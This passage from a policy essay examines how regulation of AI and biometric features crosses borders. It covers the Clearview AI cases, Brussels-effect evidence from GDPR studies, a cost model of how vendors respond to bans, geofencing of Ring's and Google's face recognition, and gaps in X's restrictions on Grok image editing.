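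The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), the tribunal read "behavioural monitoring" broadly enough to include software that automatically collects and sorts people's data for later use, even if no human is watching. A company also falls under Article 3 if its data processing relates to monitoring that its clients carry out. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

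Clearview appealed first, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It appears not to have ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds of appeal, based on a filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO. The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign governments is exempt. Rijo cautions that the filing gives an opponent's version of Clearview's case.

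In all these disputes, Clearview has argued that it has no premises or customers in the places that want to regulate it, and that it runs a search tool and does not monitor anyone's behaviour. It argues that because its clients are police and security agencies, a foreign regulator that restricts the tool interferes with another state's law enforcement. It says its crawler takes no account of location, and its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was impossible to delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show whether a person is a French citizen. Clearview also told the British Columbia court that a company must be free to leave a market whose rules it dislikes. It argued that if one photograph of one resident were enough to bring it under a province's law, the same law would apply to any website in the world that recorded a visitor's location.

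The regulators and the courts that sided with them have answers to most of these objections. Privacy International argues that immunity belongs to foreign states and that a private contractor cannot claim it. Iyer holds that a company can't escape an order about its past conduct by leaving, and that Clearview's indifference to location counts against it, because a business that needs faces from everywhere depends on its access to British Columbia. If the province had no jurisdiction, any company that gathered personal data through a global search engine would be immune from local privacy law. The claim that compliance is impossible is also weaker than it sounds, because the GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship, the Canadian order requires only best efforts, and Clearview had offered to filter out Illinois residents.

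Clearview's warning about overlapping laws is harder to dismiss. Iyer replies that the case concerns the systematic collection of billions of faces and settles nothing about a website that records a visitor's location. That is a reasonable way to decide this case, but it leaves open the wide range of cases between those two examples, including developers who train AI models on text and images from the whole web.

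A final defeat for Clearview in London would not by itself get the £7.5 million paid, since the ICO would have the same trouble collecting it as its counterparts in Rome and Athens. Clearview still has reasons to contest the case. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argues an order to delete data could end its business.

### What Illinois changed across the United States

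The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face geometry, and it lets people sue companies that don't. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in an Illinois court and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. It also required Clearview to set up an opt-out programme for Illinois residents.

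Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people on their security cameras, and the department store Macy's was a client. Hamilton writes that since the settlement, if not earlier, Clearview has sold only to federal and state agencies and their contractors. One state's law thus helped close the private market in all fifty states. But the settlement did not stop the scraping, and it gave people outside Illinois no way to opt out.

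Courts combined a separate group of lawsuits seeking money from Clearview into a nationwide class action. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it agreed in 2023 to give the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. Biometric Update put the stake at about $51.75 million, which values the whole company at about $225 million. The EU fines total nearly half that amount. On 13 July 2026, the federal appeals court threw out the settlement and sent the case back to the trial court, because residents of four states would get larger shares and nobody had separately represented the rest of the class.

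Clearview therefore accepted an American court's permanent restrictions while it ignored regulators in the EU and fought those in Britain and Canada. Enforcement explains much of the difference, because no European regulator could threaten Clearview with anything comparable to what an American court could. Clearview has its headquarters in New York and sells to American government agencies. If it defied an American injunction, it would risk being held in contempt of court, and few agencies would want a supplier in that position.

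The demands also differed. In the Illinois case, Clearview lost its private customers but kept its database and police contracts, while the European orders would have removed millions of faces from its product. Hamilton thought Clearview was unlikely to accept any settlement that "surrendered its business model". It might have fought just as hard in the United States if a court there had ordered it to delete everyone's face from its database.

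Illinois also had an advantage over a foreign country, because American states generally have to honour each other's court judgments. Clearview's offices were in another state, but moving assets from Chicago to New York would not have protected them. Evidence from American states may therefore overstate how readily a vendor will obey a country where it has no staff, property or customers.

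## When one version for the whole world is cheaper than several

Clearview AI stopped selling to private companies across the United States because a court settlement under one state's law required it to. Some companies apply one place's rules to all their customers without being required to. The usual explanation is that building and running two versions of a product can cost more than selling the stricter version to everyone. Scholars call this the California effect, or the Brussels effect when the strict rules come from the European Union.

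If vendors often found it cheaper to offer one version worldwide than several, one government could change an AI product everywhere by passing a narrow ban. The best evidence comes from websites that had to adapt to the GDPR in 2018. Most American sites gave the regulation's main benefits only to Europeans.

### From California's cars to European rules

California has regulated car exhaust more strictly than most of the United States since the 1960s. The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect after this example in *Trading Up* (1995). In Vogel's account, companies that already had to meet a strict standard lobbied for the same standard elsewhere, partly because it would burden their local competitors. Later writers have often described the effect differently, saying that a carmaker builds one clean model for the whole country because two models would cost more. Frankenreiter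 (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not argue this.

In the factory story, a driver in Texas gets a cleaner car even though Texas law has not changed, whereas in Vogel's story the law has to change first.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea for Europe in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford gives five conditions under which the EU can set rules for the world on its own. Its market must be too large for companies to abandon, its regulators must be able to write and enforce good rules, and those rules must be stricter than other countries'. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Finally, it must be difficult or expensive for a company to sell different versions of its product in different markets, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

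An EU ban on unsolicited AI calls could meet the first four conditions and still have no effect outside the EU. The calling company from the first section can check the country code before it dials, so it can easily divide its product by country.

Frankenreiter notes in ProMarket that the effect depends on companies' costs rather than the quality of the law, so it could spread a repressive government's censorship as easily as Europe's privacy rules.

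### When other countries copy the law

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules in places that do not require them to, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which a law can spread to other governments. A government may copy a law because it expects the law to work. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies, such as those that write technical standards. It may also make trade or other benefits depend on similar rules. Finally, in the route Vogel described, companies that already comply everywhere lobby for a law that binds their rivals too. Siegmann and Anderljung found this route common for Californian and American federal rules, but they knew of only one EU scheme,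 on environmental management, that had demonstrably spread that way.

A country that copies another country's law can enforce it, which it could not do with a company's voluntary choice, but it still has to use that power. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*) visited popular websites from ten countries and counted their connections to trackers, the outside services that record what visitors do, mostly for advertising. South Korea, like the EU, requires sites to get consent before tracking. Yet 75.9% of the most popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker, and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner asking for permission. Brazil modelled its privacy law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly pursued data breaches, and its most popular local sites had more trackers on average than those of any other country in the study except Australia and the United States.

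A government that hopes others will copy its ban on an AI feature should therefore watch whether they also copy the enforcement.

### A decision tree for AI

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung drew a company's decision as a tree. If the EU's rule is no stricter than the rules elsewhere, there is no stricter standard to spread to other markets. If it is stricter, the company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product in other markets or keep a separate version for them. The Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant product in other markets.

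The five factors adapt Bradford's conditions to these decisions. A large EU market keeps companies from leaving, and the larger its share of a company's total market, the more likely the company is to use the EU version elsewhere. Good regulators reduce the cost of complying and may make customers trust a compliant product. Demand inside and outside the EU also matters, because customers elsewhere may refuse a product that has become more expensive or less useful.

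The last factor is the cost of keeping two versions, which in AI depends on how early in development they have to diverge. The paper's term for an early split is "early forking". A vendor can add a disclaimer to a finished chatbot in an afternoon. If the rule concerns the data used to train the model, the vendor may have to maintain two models and make every later improvement to both.

From this they predicted that companies would extend some of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, to customers outside the EU. They thought the rules on record-keeping, risk management and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread. They expected the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI to have little effect outside the EU, because a vendor can easily limit a notice to Europe. They expected prohibitions to stay mostly local, because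 a ban removes a product from the market and leaves no compliant version to sell abroad. They saw the ban on manipulative techniques as a partial exception, because it might lead social networks to redesign their recommendation systems everywhere.

Their most confident prediction has hardly been tested, because the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies have not yet had to choose between one version and several. The expectation about prohibitions looks sound so far, though the evidence is thin. There is no sign that Clearview changed its method when the EU's ban on untargeted face scraping took effect in 2025. Disclosure requirements may have spread further than they expected, if EU law led ElevenLabs to adopt its worldwide disclosure rule.

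The paper called a federal American version of the EU's AI Act unlikely, and Congress has since spent more effort on overriding state AI laws than on writing a similar law. But South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one.

The ban on nudify tools only partly fits the prediction about prohibitions, because it also requires safeguards. That requirement makes it in part a rule about design, and such rules are more likely to spread.

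### What each response costs

Suppose a country bans a feature that a vendor sells everywhere. The table lists the relevant quantities, with invented yearly figures for a large vendor and a small one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_b | Profit from the feature in the banning country | €4 million | €20,000 |
| R_w | Profit from the feature in the rest of the world | €60 million | €100,000 |
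| S | Cost of separation | €1 million | €150,000 |
| L | Expected cost of leakage: fines and disputes when the forbidden use gets past the geofence | €500,000 | €30,000 |
| T_b | Profit from all the vendor's business in the country | €20 million | €60,000 |
| M | Cost of moving out of the regulator's reach | €10 million | €30,000 |
| F | Penalty for breaking the ban | €50 million | €500,000 |
| p | Chance of having to pay it: staying put / after moving | 80% / 40% | 5% / 1% |

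A vendor that relocates pays the cost of moving, M, plus the expected penalty, pF. A vendor that stays and ignores the law pays only pF.

| Response | Loss | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local compliance | R_b + S + L | €5.5 million | €200,000 |
| Global compliance | R_b + R_w | €64 million | €120,000 |
| Withdrawal | T_b | €20 million | €60,000 |
| Relocation | M + pF | €30 million | €35,000 |
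| Ignoring the law | pF | €40 million | €25,000 |

The large vendor switches the feature off in one country. Removing it everywhere would cost more than ten times as much.

The small vendor does best by ignoring the ban, because the regulator will probably never find it. If the regulator tripled the chance of a penalty to 15%, ignoring the ban would cost €75,000. The vendor would then do better to relocate if moving still kept it out of the regulator's reach, or to leave the country if it didn't. Local compliance is its most expensive choice because S does not shrink in proportion to sales. Even a tiny company needs somebody to write the location check, keep it working and find out what the law requires.

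A vendor gives up R_b whether it complies locally or globally, so that term cancels out. A vendor that stays and complies will remove the feature everywhere only if R_w is smaller than S + L. The size of the banning country mainly affects whether the vendor stays. It affects the choice between local and global compliance only indirectly, when so much of the vendor's business is in that country that little remains elsewhere.

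Few bans on a profitable feature will meet that condition, but many rules that only change how a feature works will. Suppose the country allows the calls if the voice says at the start that it is a machine, and this announcement puts off enough people to reduce the feature's profit by 1%. For the large vendor, R_w falls from €60 million to €600,000. Separate versions would still cost €1.5 million, so making the announcement everywhere is cheaper, as long as it reduces the profit earned abroad by less than 2.5%.

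With a rule this cheap to satisfy, the small vendor switches from breaking the law to complying worldwide. Making the announcement in every country would cost it €1,200 a year, far less than the €25,000 it risks by ignoring the law.

The comparison assumes that separation costs as much for an announcement as for a removal, although a vendor can often vary a short message by country for almost nothing. It also ignores reputation and the vendor's expectations about other countries. A vendor that thinks twenty more countries will copy the ban should count some of R_w as already lost. Where the law lets a vendor pass the duty to its customers, doing so may be cheaper than all five options in the table, since the vendor keeps most of R_b and pays mainly for a lawyer to write the contract clause.

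### Google and Facebook were unusual

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere. Many people took this as proof of the Brussels effect. The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer had predicted in 2000 that companies would struggle to maintain separate privacy practices for Europeans and Americans.

Frankenreiter tested the claim by collecting the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular sites in the United States run by companies outside the EU. The rest were versions for German and British visitors, which had to comply with the GDPR and served mostly as a comparison group.

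Many American policies changed around the deadline, but usually not by much. Between April and July 2018, 133 of the 357 sites added no new text. Only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did. The average American policy grew by about 17%, and the average European one by about 60%.

New text in a policy does not necessarily give anyone new rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but introduced a list of rights with "If you're an EEA user", so Americans could read about rights they did not have. (The EEA is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.) Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not the one on its American site.

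To measure actual rights, Frankenreiter had coders read the policies of 246 sites and score them on nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have one's data deleted. By October 2018, the 150 American sites in the sample met an average of 2.98 requirements for European customers but only 1.23 for Americans. Ten of them met more than half of the requirements for Americans, compared with 52 for Europeans. The average for sites in the European group had risen from 1.57 to 6.13.

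Separation was common in these figures, but they don't explain why a minority chose one standard for everyone. To find out, Frankenreiter looked at 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. Larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. If the cost of separation explained the choice, smaller sites should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, as in the comparison above, and so should sites with many European visitors.

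Dating and adult sites stood out, with about an 81% chance of adopting one standard for everyone in the statistical model, against about 24% for an online shop with the same number of visitors. Such sites have an obvious reason to promise all their customers discretion. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may also have wanted to calm their critics and prevent new American laws. Facebook announced its global policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, just after the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data.

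The test provides little evidence about small companies, for which the cost theory makes its clearest prediction. Nearly all the American sites came from a list of the 500 most visited, and even a site at the 25th percentile for traffic had about 22 million visits a month.

Voluntary promises are also easy to take back. In April 2018, Airbnb told its users they could ask it to erase their personal information, but from January 2019 its policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook kept its global policy but, before the GDPR took effect, replaced its European subsidiary with an American one as the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Its promises to those users were similar, though European regulators would find them harder to enforce.

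### A small change outside the law's reach

A larger study found some support for the Brussels effect. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. About every two weeks, they counted the outside companies' domains that each site contacted when its home page loaded. A page may contact one company for advertisements, another to count visitors and a third to play a video, and each can receive data about the visitor.

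At about 62% of the sites, neither the company nor its audience was in the EU, so the GDPR did not apply. When the law took effect, the number of outside domains still fell by 2.2% at these sites, compared with 7.6% at sites run by European companies for a European audience. The number of domains that placed cookies (small files that let a company recognise the same browser later) fell more, by 3.1% at the sites outside the law and 10.4% at the fully European ones.

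The GDPR therefore had a small, temporary effect on sites beyond its reach. By November 2018 these sites contacted more outside domains than before. Their use of cookies also returned to its earlier level, then fell again in October at all kinds of site. Peukert and colleagues suspect that this later fall had more to do with Safari and Firefox, which had begun to block tracking cookies.

The study makes only cautious claims about cause, because the GDPR affected so much of the web that no clean comparison group existed. It did find that piracy sites, which have little reason to obey any privacy law, showed no significant change. Some sites outside the EU may also have cut their third-party services because they weren't sure whether the law covered them, rather than because they chose to do more than they knew it required.

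### The same site from Frankfurt and from Ohio

In more recent studies, researchers load the same pages from different countries and compare what arrives. Yu and colleagues visited 525 of the world's most popular sites from identical virtual computers rented in ten countries, then compared the 420 sites that loaded in every country. Sites made an average of 4.2 tracker connections when visited from Germany, 5.3 from Spain, 11.2 from Australia and 11.7 from California. Visitors in the two EU countries encountered about half as many trackers as visitors elsewhere.

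Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) displayed a cookie banner in all ten countries, and 97 displayed none anywhere. Most of the others showed one in only two or three countries, nearly always Germany and Spain, sometimes with Brazil or California, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* (2026). Yu and colleagues read the 28% as a moderate Brussels effect, but describe EU law mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe and does little for anyone else.

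Even the 28% may overstate the effect. A site could show banners everywhere because several countries require some notice, or because its operator never changed the default setting. Sites that show everyone a banner may also treat visitors differently depending on where they are. On 36 of the sites, German visitors who ignored the banner encountered 48.5% fewer trackers than those who accepted. In California, the reduction was only 21.1%, Help Net Security reports.

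*RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with a different list of trackers. The study loaded 743 popular sites from eight places, both without touching the banner and after accepting everything. Before any click, sites loaded in Chrome contacted an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains for a visitor in France and 48.5 for one in Ohio. After the visitors accepted everything, the averages rose to 33.9 and 56.2. The sites' behavior seemed to depend mainly on where the visitor was, and much less on where the sites' servers were.

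The French visitor's protection therefore depends heavily on not clicking "accept", and most people do click it. The Ohio figure matters more for the theory of global compliance, because nearly eight years after the GDPR took effect, operators that had already built a version with few trackers for France were still sending a different one to Ohio.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different parts of a website, and those parts cost different amounts to separate.

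A company can restrict a right to Europeans by adding half a sentence to its privacy policy. Extending the right to everyone costs more, because staff must answer each request and the company loses data it could have used. Most companies therefore kept the new rights for Europeans.

The outside services that Peukert and colleagues counted are built into web pages, so an operator that deleted a little-used analytics tool from its page template in 2018 deleted it for every visitor. Keeping the tool only for Americans would have meant maintaining two templates for a small benefit. Most of the change happened at less popular sites, while the thousand most popular hardly changed, which also fits the cost theory.

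With the right software, a site operator can easily vary banners and the trackers behind them by a visitor's location. Companies such as OneTrust sell widely used consent tools that can check where a visitor is and hold back trackers accordingly. This may also explain why the early change faded. Separate versions were expensive while operators rushed to meet a deadline, and they became cheaper as other companies began to sell tools for them. No study has tested that explanation directly.

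AI vendors can vary a filter by country as easily as a cookie banner, but a change to the training data is even harder to confine to one country than a change to a page template. A narrow ban that vendors can satisfy with a filter will therefore probably change the product only in that country, while one that requires them to retrain the model is more likely to change it everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly argued that if complying required fundamental changes to a *foundation model*, a general model on which companies build many products, its developer might prefer to make them once for all markets.

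### Facebook's face recognition

Two large companies have removed a biometric feature worldwide, and both cases look at first like the Brussels effect.

Facebook's software recognised people in photographs and suggested their names. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook asked users in the EU whether they wanted the feature but left it on by default for many Americans, although it had said at the time that it would use face recognition only for people who turned it on. Frankenreiter notes that this mismatch became one of the grounds for Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. Facebook first responded to European law by complying only in Europe, so it could clearly run the feature differently on two continents.

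In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down the face recognition system everywhere and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Meta cited growing public concern and said that regulators had not yet provided clear rules.

No law had banned the feature. Illinois required consent, and earlier in 2021 a court had approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users there who said it had never asked for theirs. Accumulated lawsuits and uncertainty about the next one were therefore part of the cause. Facebook could have switched the feature off only in Illinois, but that would not have protected it from Texas, which sued over the old feature in 2022 and obtained $1.4 billion in 2024. The feature probably earned little directly, so R_w was small, while L was large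 and hard to predict. Meta was also under intense criticism that autumn after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents, and nobody outside the company can say how much that contributed.

Meta had removed face recognition everywhere, but has since brought it back for narrower purposes, market by market. In October 2024 it announced that it was testing the technology to compare faces in suspected scam advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, and to let people recover locked accounts with a video selfie. It initially left out the EU, Britain, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, then extended the tools to Britain and the EU in 2025 after talking to regulators there.

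### Microsoft's emotion inference

Microsoft sold a service called Azure Face that other companies could build into their own products. One of its functions guessed from a photograph whether a person was happy, angry or sad. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire this function, along with guesses about gender, age, hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to adapt. Microsoft said that experts do not agree on what an emotion is, that the guesses may not hold across different regions and groups of people, and that the function raised privacy concerns.

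European law is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools entered the AI Act too late. The version under discussion in 2022 put emotion recognition among the lower-risk systems and mainly required companies to tell people about it, according to Siegmann and Anderljung's summary of the proposal. Microsoft may have anticipated a ban, since the EU's data-protection authorities had called for a much wider one in 2021. But even the final ban would have let Microsoft keep selling the function for many other uses.

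Microsoft's own account is more plausible, because a function that gives unreliable answers is a risk to the seller in every country and costs little to drop if few customers depend on it. But Microsoft kept the ability in Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to blind people, which suggests that it objected more to particular uses than to the technology.

Microsoft's documentation for its Face service now lists emotion and gender detection as retired. The service still offers guesses about age, smiles, hair and make-up, but only under restrictions. Customers can still ask a general AI model to guess someone's mood from a picture.

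## Switching a feature off inside one border

Amazon's Ring doorbells can recognise a visitor's face in Indiana but not in neighbouring Illinois, although the cameras, app and servers are the same in both states. Switching a feature off only where the law restricts it is usually the cheapest response for a large vendor, but it requires a geofence to determine which side of the border a device is on.

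### How a vendor decides where someone is

The cheapest way to estimate a customer's location is from their internet address, a number that every connected device reveals to the services it contacts. Commercial databases match these addresses to places. They usually get the country right but often get the state or city wrong, because an internet provider may route customers in one state through equipment in another.

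A Google Nest doorbell in Indiana lost face recognition after its owner switched to T-Mobile home internet, nickz1 reported in *Familiar face detection disabled after changing internet provider*, a thread on Google's support forum. The new internet address appeared to be in Illinois, where Google withholds the feature. The Nest account had the correct home address, but a Google support employee replied that the company could do nothing if the provider was the cause.

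A vendor can also check the region a customer chose for the account, the billing address, the phone number, or the location a device works out from satellites and nearby Wi-Fi. Or it can rely on a licence clause that forbids use in a certain place.

Many people get past these checks without trying, such as a traveller visiting the country with the ban, someone who lives just inside its border, or staff at a local branch of a business with its head office abroad.

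| Signal | Does the traveller get past it? | Does the neighbour? | Does the business's branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Often, when roaming on a foreign mobile plan that routes data through its home country | Yes, if the provider's equipment is across the border | Yes, if the branch connects through head office |
| Account region | Yes | Only with an account opened across the border | Yes, if head office opened the account |
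| Billing address | Yes | Only with a card registered across the border | Yes, if head office pays |
| Phone number | Yes | Yes, with a number kept from a previous home | Yes, if head office supplies the phones |
| Device location | No | No | No |
| Licence clause | Yes, unless they read it and obey | Yes, unless they read it and obey | Less often, because its lawyers may read it |

Device location is the most accurate signal, but many devices can't measure it, and people can refuse to share it.

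A vendor that combines several signals has to decide what to do when they disagree. Blocking the feature whenever any signal points to the place with the ban cuts off people who are entitled to use it, while blocking only when every signal agrees misses more people who should be blocked. In 2025 Apple took the more lenient approach with a translation feature in its AirPods earphones. It withheld the feature only from people who were in the EU and had an Apple account registered there, so an American on holiday in Rome could keep using it, as could an Italian in New York.

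Wyze, which makes inexpensive home cameras, appears to have been stricter. In a thread on the company's forum, *How do I correct the state I live in?*, a customer who had moved from Illinois to Louisiana wrote that they still could not turn on face recognition after updating their address. Another customer wrote that a Wyze employee had confirmed a block in a state missing from the company's public list, so Louisiana may have been blocked too. But some people in blocked states could still turn the feature on with older cameras.

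### What the three biometric laws require

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the law behind the Clearview AI settlement, is the hardest of the three to comply with when using a doorbell. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, so the doorbell's owner could also be liable.

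The Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* requires notice and consent, but neither has to be in writing. It covers only capture for a commercial purpose, a condition Amazon is more likely to meet than a householder.

Portland, Oregon, has a stricter ban that covers a smaller area. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* bars private entities from using face recognition in places open to the public, even with a customer's consent. These places include shops, restaurants and hotels, according to Hunton's *Portland, Oregon Becomes First Jurisdiction in U.S. to Ban the Commercial Use*.

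| Place | Who can enforce the law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Any person whose rights a company violates | $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one (more if the actual loss is greater), plus legal fees |
| Texas | Only the state's attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Portland | Any person injured by a material violation | $1,000 per day for each violation, plus legal fees |

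Since August 2024, an Illinois resident can recover damages only once when the same company repeatedly scans their face by the same method. A company whose doorbells scanned a million people there without releases would still owe at least $1 billion if all of them won negligence claims.

Texas loosened its law in January 2026, exempting AI that a company develops or deploys to prevent or detect crime and security incidents. A doorbell maker could try to use that exemption, but it would have to explain how alerting someone to a friend's arrival serves that purpose.

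### Ring's Familiar Faces

Amazon launched Familiar Faces in December 2025. The feature lets the app name the person at the door instead of just reporting that someone is there. To do that, the system has to examine the face of everyone who comes close enough. Amazon does the processing on its own servers. The feature is off by default, and Amazon withholds it in Illinois, Texas and Portland.

The block in Portland probably goes further than the city's ordinance requires. A private house is not normally a place of public accommodation, so most home doorbells would fall outside the ban. But Ring's cameras also hang outside shops, and blocking the whole city is simpler than checking what kind of building each camera is on.

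Before the launch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked Amazon whether it would offer the feature in Washington State, in Europe, and in the roughly 16 American states that require opt-in consent for sensitive data. Amazon replied in writing without naming any of these places. It said that it expects customers to obey the law and that a message in the app reminds them they may need consent. EFF also asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner, and Amazon referred EFF to the same answer.

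Amazon switches the feature off in three places and makes its customers responsible for complying with the law elsewhere. EFF argues that this may not be enough, because Amazon collects and stores the face data. Colorado requires consent from companies that decide how to use biometric data, and Maryland essentially prohibits collecting it from bystanders, yet Ring excludes neither state. Enforcement seems to explain which places Ring excludes. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle a lawsuit that included claims about Nest cameras, and Facebook had already paid large settlements in Texas and Illinois. Washington State has never enforced the biometric law it passed in 2017, although a stronger law from 2023 lets individuals sue.

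Making the owner responsible for getting consent works badly for a doorbell, because an owner can ask a babysitter but not a courier who hasn't arrived yet. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, Amazon (2025) wrote that people recorded by someone else's device should contact its owner. Amazon's drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. Markey's office objected that drivers might have to send deletion requests to hundreds or thousands of homes, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

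The geofence also depends on where the camera is, not where the person lives. A Ring camera on a friend's porch in Indiana can scan the face of a visitor from Chicago, although a Ring camera at the visitor's own home would not.

Amazon expanded Familiar Faces in 2026. It launched the feature in Britain in April, according to the complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), and extended it to some older, lower-resolution cameras. According to Ring's current American help page, *Familiar Faces*, the feature is still unavailable in the original three places and is also unavailable in Quebec "due to specific legislation".

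British owners get much the same tool with a sterner warning. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces (beta)*, visitors may withdraw their consent at any time, and the owner must then delete their profile without delay. But deleting a profile does not stop the camera from detecting the same face on the next visit. A visitor who wants no more scans must either stay away or persuade the owner to turn the feature off.

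### Different maps from the same laws

Other camera makers also block face recognition in Illinois, but they differ on which other states to exclude. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* lists the feature as unavailable on Nest cameras in Illinois but doesn't mention Texas, despite the settlement there. In both states, Google withheld Ask Photos, a feature of its photo app that lets people search and edit their pictures by describing what they want. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* notes that the feature needs the app to group pictures by face, but Google didn't explain the exclusion.

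Wyze has since restricted the feature in more places. A customer in *Friendly Faces*, another forum thread, described a notice that listed Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec. Wyze's *Friendly Faces Troubleshooting* now lists the feature as prohibited in Illinois and as having "limited functionality" in ten other places, including California, Virginia and New York City.

These companies' maps differ much more than they would if each company were simply applying the text of the laws. Each seems to be estimating how likely it is to be sued, and a small firm like Wyze has more to fear from one large judgment than Google does. In January 2024, a federal court in Illinois let some biometric claims proceed against Anker, the maker of eufy cameras, over software that told known faces from unknown ones, according to Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Partially Dismisses Wiretapping BIPA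 Claims Involving Home Security Products* (2024).

Geofencing a feature can also lead to lawsuits in places where the feature stays on. In June 2026, Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face the feature had scanned. In the complaint, he cites the three exclusions as evidence that Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" and argues that it chooses not to give other Americans the same protection.

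In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports Amazon's arguments that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise. The second argument is strong, because a company that follows a strict law in Illinois doesn't thereby admit that Virginia has the same law. The first is less attractive, since a passer-by has almost no way to find out which doorbells were scanning faces.

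Google faces similar claims. A court combined three lawsuits over Nest cameras in September, according to *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026). SmarterArticles reported that no court had found either company liable by early November. If one of these cases succeeds, local compliance will become more expensive, because switching a feature off in one state will help plaintiffs in the other forty-nine.

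### Grok's two limits

A feature is harder to switch off in one jurisdiction on a chatbot than on a doorbell, which stays in one place, because a chatbot's users travel and can often reach the same model through several apps. X ran into this problem in January 2026, when it tried to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised pictures of real people.

X said it would stop the Grok account, which people summon by mentioning it in a post, from editing pictures of real people to put them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothes. This limit applied worldwide, including to paying subscribers. X also restricted image-making through the account to subscribers so that it could hold abusers accountable. In places where generating images of real people in such clothes is illegal, X said it would also use a geofence to block it, both in the Grok account and in the version of Grok built into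 X. X did not list those places in its announcement.

Gaps in the block appeared within a day. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that the Associated Press could still use the editing tool through an "Edit image" button on X, without a subscription, and on the separate Grok website and app. A user in California with a free account could also generate pictures of people in bikinis.

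Little of this had to do with geography. X had applied its worldwide rule to one way of reaching the image model and left others unrestricted. The Guardian found that the standalone app would still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. Reuters then had nine reporters in the United States and Britain test the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, often warning it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. X had made the most progress on the public Grok account, which had largely stopped producing such images by then.

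After the announcement, Britain's Ofcom continued its investigation, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The EU's ban on nudify systems now also applies to Grok. A filter on the public account will not satisfy that ban if the separate app still readily makes forbidden pictures for people in the EU. X's own rule is stricter than the EU's in one respect, because the EU's probably doesn't cover a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini.

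### Illinois and AI therapy

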